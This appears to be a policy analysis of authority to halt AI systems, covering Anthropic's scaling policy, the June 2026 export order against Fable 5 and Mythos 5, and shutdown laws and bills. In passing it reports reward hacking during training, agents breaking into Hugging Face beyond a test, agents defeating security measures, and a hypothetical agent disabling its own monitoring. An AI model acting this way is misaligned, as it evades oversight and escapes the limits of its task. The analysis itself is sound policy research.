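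Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

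The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some said that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. A related complaint is that if Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, cannot keep such a promise, no competitor has a reason to make one.

Anthropic's argument about competition is much stronger for misuse than for dangers from the model itself. If a model would help criminals build a weapon and a rival is about to release one that is just as helpful, a pause by Anthropic alone prevents little. But a pause does remove the danger that Anthropic's own model will act against its developers, whatever rivals do. The old promise covered both kinds of danger.

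Anthropic still has two narrower commitments to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. It will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race against a rival with weak safety measures, when the pressure to skip precautions would be greatest.

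In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Any company can do that, but Anthropic has done it at least twice. Perez notes that in August 2026 the company disclosed two earlier delays. In February it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model was collecting rewards without doing its tasks as intended, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. These cases suggest that Anthropic will sometimes stop without a binding promise. But it kept both delays secret at the time, and a binding promise matters most when stopping is so expensive that the company would rather continue.

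### What stands behind the authority

Anthropic could drop its promise because it controls the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI's committee has firmer legal support. The company's memorandum with California requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security decisions. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto.

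Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter, as chair, may not sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend all its meetings. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a further commitment that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain reported that ten months later every nonprofit director except Kolter still sat on that board. It also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. A committee of part-time directors can refuse to approve a release that the company brings to it, but it is much less likely to discover on its own that a test in progress has gone wrong.

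Even a clear legal right to make a decision can fail if the people who must carry it out refuse to accept it. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the power to do so, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on the board. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, lost their seats.

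The board had removed a person and had not tried to stop a model. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. The directors had told the staff little about their reasons, and many employees stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through. A board that halted one model and published its evidence might meet less resistance. It would still depend on engineers who can resign and on a cloud supplier with its own interests, so it would need to convince at least some of them.

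Anthropic's share structure protects its leaders from pressure by other shareholders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes the structure in the company's filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose this control if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

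Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot vote out directors for halting a profitable model or for refusing to halt a dangerous one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, takes part in ordinary decisions about halts and also belongs to the group with the deciding vote. The trust can act against him by changing the board, but that is too slow to stop a system in an emergency. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Google DeepMind has no comparable trust. It belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes.

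### Employees and outside evaluators

The OpenAI staff who brought Altman back showed that employees acting together can overrule a board. Individual employees have much weaker rights. At Anthropic they can report suspected breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to silence safety concerns. At least 200 employees also see the complete risk reports. These measures help information reach the people who decide, but they give no employee the right to stop a model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closer to giving that right, because particular teams are expected to pause work without waiting for executives.

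Giving every employee the right to stop a system would produce many wrongful halts. If each of 1,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a system by mistake in a given week, somebody would do so in about 63 percent of weeks. Limiting the right to the people who run or monitor a system would avoid most of these halts, as would limiting it to a short pause, after which someone else decides whether to continue. Employees would also need protection from retaliation, because one who needlessly stops an expensive training run has more to fear than one who files a report.

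In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The signatories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a right to stop their own employers' systems.

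In September Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that the companies coordinate checkpoints as their models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. Shared checkpoints would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, because a company that stopped at one would not fall behind rivals that also had to stop. But as Perez observes, the proposals concern the pace of development and do not specify who may stop a system that is already running.

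Evaluators inside a company would mainly change whose knowledge informs decisions about halting a model. An outsider who had seen the warnings of 27 June might have disagreed with OpenAI's responders, but would have needed someone to tell. Anthropic's existing rules bar outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, require the trust to approve their selection, and let them publish their disagreements. But the process is too slow for responding to such warnings, because reviewers receive a risk report within a week of the board and then have 30 days to comment. To prevent a missed halt, evaluators would need to see incidents as they happen and be able to alert a body such as OpenAI's committee directly. Letting evaluators impose a short pause themselves would be a stronger safeguard, but they could also use that power against a company they disliked.

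### Switching off a customer

An AI company can also halt someone else's system by refusing to supply the model it runs on. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. No safety concern was involved, and none of the safety frameworks covers such a decision. A supplier needs only a contract that permits the cutoff, and it has more power over the customer when switching to another model is harder.

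In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, government lawyers argued in court papers that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic answered that it could not do this once the military was running the model. Judge Lin later found the fear of sabotage hard to believe.

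Who could stop an Anthropic model depended on where it ran. A supplier that runs a model on servers it controls can cut off a customer in moments. Customers can prevent this by running the model on servers the supplier can't reach, as armed forces often prefer to do. This keeps the supplier from abusing its power to halt the model, but also from stopping the model there if it later proves dangerous.

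## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. This was the first time a US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The halt lasted less than three weeks.

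### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

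On Thursday 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call scheduled for another topic. Officials spent hours on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Both models were still running when a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

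The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models kept running.

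On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss with the government which other partners could have it.

### Is using a model an export?

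US export rules cover information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public rulemaking. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that those letters usually concerned specific buyers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

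Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other permits a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for that worry. But the second provision is a strange basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

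More basically, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. The user receives answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

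According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department might respond that access amounts to a transfer of technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still do not treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous answers could themselves count as controlled technology. That theory might support a narrower order, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

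The department probably used export law because it had no better legal option. Christakis reviews the alternatives in *The Anthropic episode*. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat that came largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No agency can recall AI software from the market. Christakis concludes that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, and that the order distinguished between Americans and foreigners because of the law they had to use.

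Because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, the government halted the models for Americans too, without any clear legal power to do so. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With such data, a company could comply with a future order by cutting off only foreigners.

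Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But it preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Lutnick's letter did not formally contradict it.

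### Two accounts of the same report

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used it, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

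Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, describes a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later said that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the first statement had not mentioned. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

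Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The officials' view counts for more than Anthropic's, since they had no obvious reason to take the company's side.

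Anthropic therefore has the better case about what Amazon found, but this does not fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, and nobody at the White House could be sure on Friday afternoon how much more of that model's ability a determined attacker might reach. On that view, Amazon's examples were a warning sign, and it hardly mattered that weaker models could reproduce them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

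*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests that a government could apply. It could restrict only models that give an adversary something not already available elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's evidence is a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. However, the second test would also have applied to GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Officials told Axios that no rival model had reached the level of Mythos, but they published no measure of that level.

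To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also refuses more harmless requests than before. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were also that strong, a warning and a deadline for adding the filter might have been enough.

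### One department's decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. More departments would therefore have reviewed a licence application to switch the models back on than had to approve the order to switch them off. Lutnick did not act alone, since White House officials and the Treasury Secretary had joined the calls with Anthropic. But they all worked for the same president, and no court or independent body had to approve the order.

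Kessler denied that a phone call had caused the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre. The public has seen neither an evaluation nor the standard that Fable 5 failed to meet. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for both in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

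Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Four days later Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power.

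Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic was already doing, and the company had already called for stricter testing. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much Anthropic conceded as a result of having its best products offline. But it was in a poor position to refuse requests, and there was no published list of conditions it could cite to show that it had done enough.

Whoever controls the list can also choose who gets a valuable technology first. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Nothing like this is known to have happened, and the think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the example shows that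 a government can abuse a partial restart as easily as a halt.

### OpenAI's turn

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. An official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, whoever made it.

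Within two weeks, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. About 20 companies received the model on 26 June, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The administration gave its approval on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model generally a day later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

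This weakens the theory that the administration was interested only in Anthropic. Still, OpenAI waited 13 days to sell a new product, while Anthropic lost one that customers were already using. The difference may be due partly to timing and partly to OpenAI having agreed when asked.

OpenAI's delay is in some ways more troubling than Anthropic's case, because OpenAI received only a request, which left it and its customers no order to challenge. Anthropic's letter cited statutes, and a court could have examined it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. The administration reportedly completed its framework for that path in August but kept it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October.

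### Users abroad

The order cut off foreign governments and companies without notice, and they had no way to appeal to the department. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that they included Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models. The order therefore interrupted some of the work that could have shown whether it was justified. A British member of parliament said that hospitals had been using Fable 5. In France, politicians from the far left to the far right called for less dependence on American technology, and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can switch off.

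The United States had just ruled out the same dependence for itself. The week before the order, a presidential memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American national security staff rely on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Christakis rejects the popular European description of the order as a kill switch aimed at Europe. The government had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everybody, and Americans lost it too. He objects to the order because nationality is a bad guide to danger. The order covered a French engineer defending a power grid but not an American criminal. He is probably right about the motive, but losing a tool does the same harm to a hospital whether or not anyone intended it.

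Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such orders push users towards models that the US government cannot halt. The day after the halt, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone can download and advertised its borderless access. A Japanese laboratory promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Companies cannot build a model in a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. But if many customers switch to models that run on their own computers, future halts will affect fewer systems, even when they are well justified.

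### What speed can justify

The best argument for the order is its speed. Amazon raised the alarm on Thursday, and Fable 5 was offline by Friday night. Hoefer endorses neither of his two tests, but he points out that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken far longer than an attacker needed. The controls also ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a specific repair and the government had tested it.

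This is a good defence of the first day or two, but it does not explain why the department published no reasons in the following two weeks. Publishing the jailbreak would have been dangerous, but the department could have published its standard without the technique and immediately given Anthropic the full evidence in private. The letter also set no end date, a common weakness of emergency measures. The halt was short because both sides wanted a settlement, and nothing in the order would have prevented it from lasting much longer.

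The order was also clumsy as an emergency measure. For two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models. Rozenshtein warned at the time that those employees might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The power Anthropic had asked for

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had published a call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. The government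 could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with repeated violations.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that protect its own dominance. After the order, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, wrote that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had brought the order on himself by spreading fear. Anthropic replied that it still wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, but under a law and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

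The proposal would have made it harder to single out one company, because the same tests would apply to every large developer. It fits the events of June less well, because testing before release does not help much when somebody reports a new weakness two days later. The government would still need the power to act overnight on incomplete evidence, and that power carries most of the danger of abuse. Congress has since taken up bills that deal with such emergencies.

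Anthropic chose not to challenge the order in court, but a customer did. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential". When asked about the suit, Anthropic referred to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for helping to resolve the matter.

HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better to negotiate than to sue. Anthropic's record supports this. It won an early court order in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the litigation went on for months, whereas negotiating in the June dispute got its models back in under three weeks. However, the Pentagon litigation forced the government to hand over its evidence, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes as "slim". Because Anthropic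 settled the June dispute privately, the Commerce Department avoided similar scrutiny from the company best able to contest its claims.

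## Laws and bills that let officials order a shutdown

The Commerce Department used export law to halt two Anthropic models in June 2026, probably because no US statute lets an official halt a running AI system. Few other countries have such a law. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. He counted any rule that lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or makes developers build in a way to stop the system.

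The seven laws and bills come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Only three deal with a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information services, and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly stop a service or a particular use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the hidden labels that identify AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

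Two American proposals would go further. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. By October it had not moved past a House subcommittee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. On 18 November, a report to California's governor recommended a state power to order shutdowns.

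| | Who can order a halt | Trigger | What stops | For how long | Review | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Anything from one account to the whole system | No limit | The Secretary within a week; a federal appeals court | Not stated |
| California's recommendations (no bill yet) | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | AI models | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |
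| EU AI Act, Article 93 (enacted) | European Commission | When "necessary and appropriate" | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | No limit | EU courts | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) (enacted) | No official; a human overseer at the organisation using the system | Not stated | A high-risk system in operation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| South Korea, Article 60 (enacted) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | An AI or other "intelligent information" service | Not stated | The recipient may refuse for "good cause" | Not stated |

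Neither the enacted provisions nor the House bill sets conditions a company could meet to get its system back. Whoever orders the halt therefore decides in practice when it ends, which lets them bargain.

### Europe and Asia

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The developer must supply the button, and the organisation using the system appoints the person who may press it. That organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. No public authority may press the button or order anyone else to do so. The system must stop "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define and which is hard to identify for an AI agent halfway through a series of payments.

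National authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall high-risk systems under other articles of the Act. As Perez points out, the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, so authorities can use these powers indirectly to stop a running system. But a company may have up to fifteen working days to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, which is reasonable for a defective product but very long when an AI agent is breaking into computers.

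Article 93 lets the European Commission order the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind other companies build their systems on, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies directly to such models. The "necessary and appropriate" standard gives the Commission wide discretion, though an order would affect only the European market.

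South Korea has allowed emergency shutdowns since 2020. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate one, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. The agency can act before anyone is hurt. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies install the shutdown function, so an agency may order a company to use a function it was not required to install. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the function might work.

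Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution is dedicated to it. Any agency can wrongly order a halt on its own, and when a halt is necessary, each agency may wait for another to order it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a temporary suspension or a recall themselves. Chinese regulators can also suspend AI services, but mainly to control illegal content.

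### One incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

A hypothetical company rents out an AI agent that books freight for ports and orders supplies for hospitals. Its engineers discover that the agent has changed a setting, which stopped the monitoring software from recording some of the agent's actions. A few bookings have gone wrong, but nobody has been hurt and the losses are small.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company must also sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, a company that released the model this spring is exempt because it earned nothing from that model last year, but the company is covered if the phrase means its models in general and if those earned enough. The Secretary of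 Homeland Security must update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and can therefore decide which companies the law covers before any incident occurs.

The company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the agent could run for two weeks before the government learned of the incident. The company also has some discretion, since engineers who attributed the changed setting to an ordinary software bug would not think there was an incident to report.

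If the company does report it on Thursday, the Secretary must then decide whether a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary has to judge whether the freight agent concealed its actions or changed the setting by accident while doing something else.

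The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to AI that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require any harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent that misunderstands a task and books the wrong ship. A Secretary who wanted to halt a large AI company's system could therefore probably find a reason. However, the incident must already have "occurred", so the Secretary could not act on strong evidence that an agent was about to do something terrible if it had not yet done anything wrong.

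The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but can act without their agreement. The response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could mean suspending a few port accounts or shutting the agent down everywhere, including in hospitals. The Secretary has the most discretion in making this choice. The bill requires the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing general rules about shutdown capabilities, but does not repeat that requirement for individual orders.

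The company must then carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn users, and the department checks that it has done so. Penalties for disobeying can reach $20 million a day. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could not afford to refuse for long. But the bill forgives violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of finding it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might pay nothing.

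The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during that process. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The Secretary must send Congress a report, but the bill sets no deadline for that either. Freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public information the company submits, so outsiders might never see the evidence.

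Suppose the engineers repair the agent by the following Monday. The 48 hours for requesting reconsideration have passed, and the bill provides no other way to ask the Secretary to lift the order. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no standard for restarting the agent, so the Secretary could lift the order that afternoon or first demand changes that have little to do with the incident.

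The bill also fits the two real cases of summer 2026 poorly. The June order concerned a way for people to misuse a model, and the bill covers misuse only if the model itself does something unintended. The bill would have given officials no new power in that case, but it would have left their power under export law intact. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill excludes conduct during "structured testing", and lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion still applies once agents have escaped from the test. The posted draft dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

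### California changes its mind

Two years earlier, California's legislature had tried to require an off-switch through Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Perez credits the bill with being the first to address the harm that a shutdown can itself cause, because it would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. He describes the AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal that would let officials halt a system already in use.

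Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his argument that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Two years later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security measures. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revived the vetoed bill's idea of a kill switch.

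Under that order, state officials and four outside experts considered how companies and the state could make sure someone can shut down a dangerous model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises their recommendations. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

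The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A company that promptly stops its own system would have little to fear from the state, so officials would gain less leverage by threatening a halt. But officials would lose time asking the company to act and waiting for an answer. The power would not have helped in July, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents and so had not refused to contain them.

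Other recommendations address that problem more directly. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An official deciding whether to halt a model would depend heavily on what auditors reported.

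None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. If a state official ordered one of them to shut down a model completely, users everywhere would lose it.

### What was missing in past incidents

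Perez's study of AI incidents, which found no stop in about 80 percent of cases, gives some idea of which legal powers would have made a difference. Perez took 1,480 incidents from a public database, covering 2003 to 2026, and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. He resolved disagreements between the models under rules he had registered in advance.

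Officials and judges already stop AI systems fairly often without a special statute. In 2021, for instance, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, which it could do because it already licensed such tests. Of the 241 stops, agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, infrastructure providers cut systems off in 34, and built-in technical cut-offs account for the rest.

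When a stop was possible but nobody had the means to carry it out, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. Legal authority was missing in 92 percent of these cases for economic harm, 90 percent for harm to society and 83 percent for harm from false or damaging information. It was missing in only 20 percent for physical harm, where the technology was usually missing instead. The technology was also usually missing for systems that act on their own.

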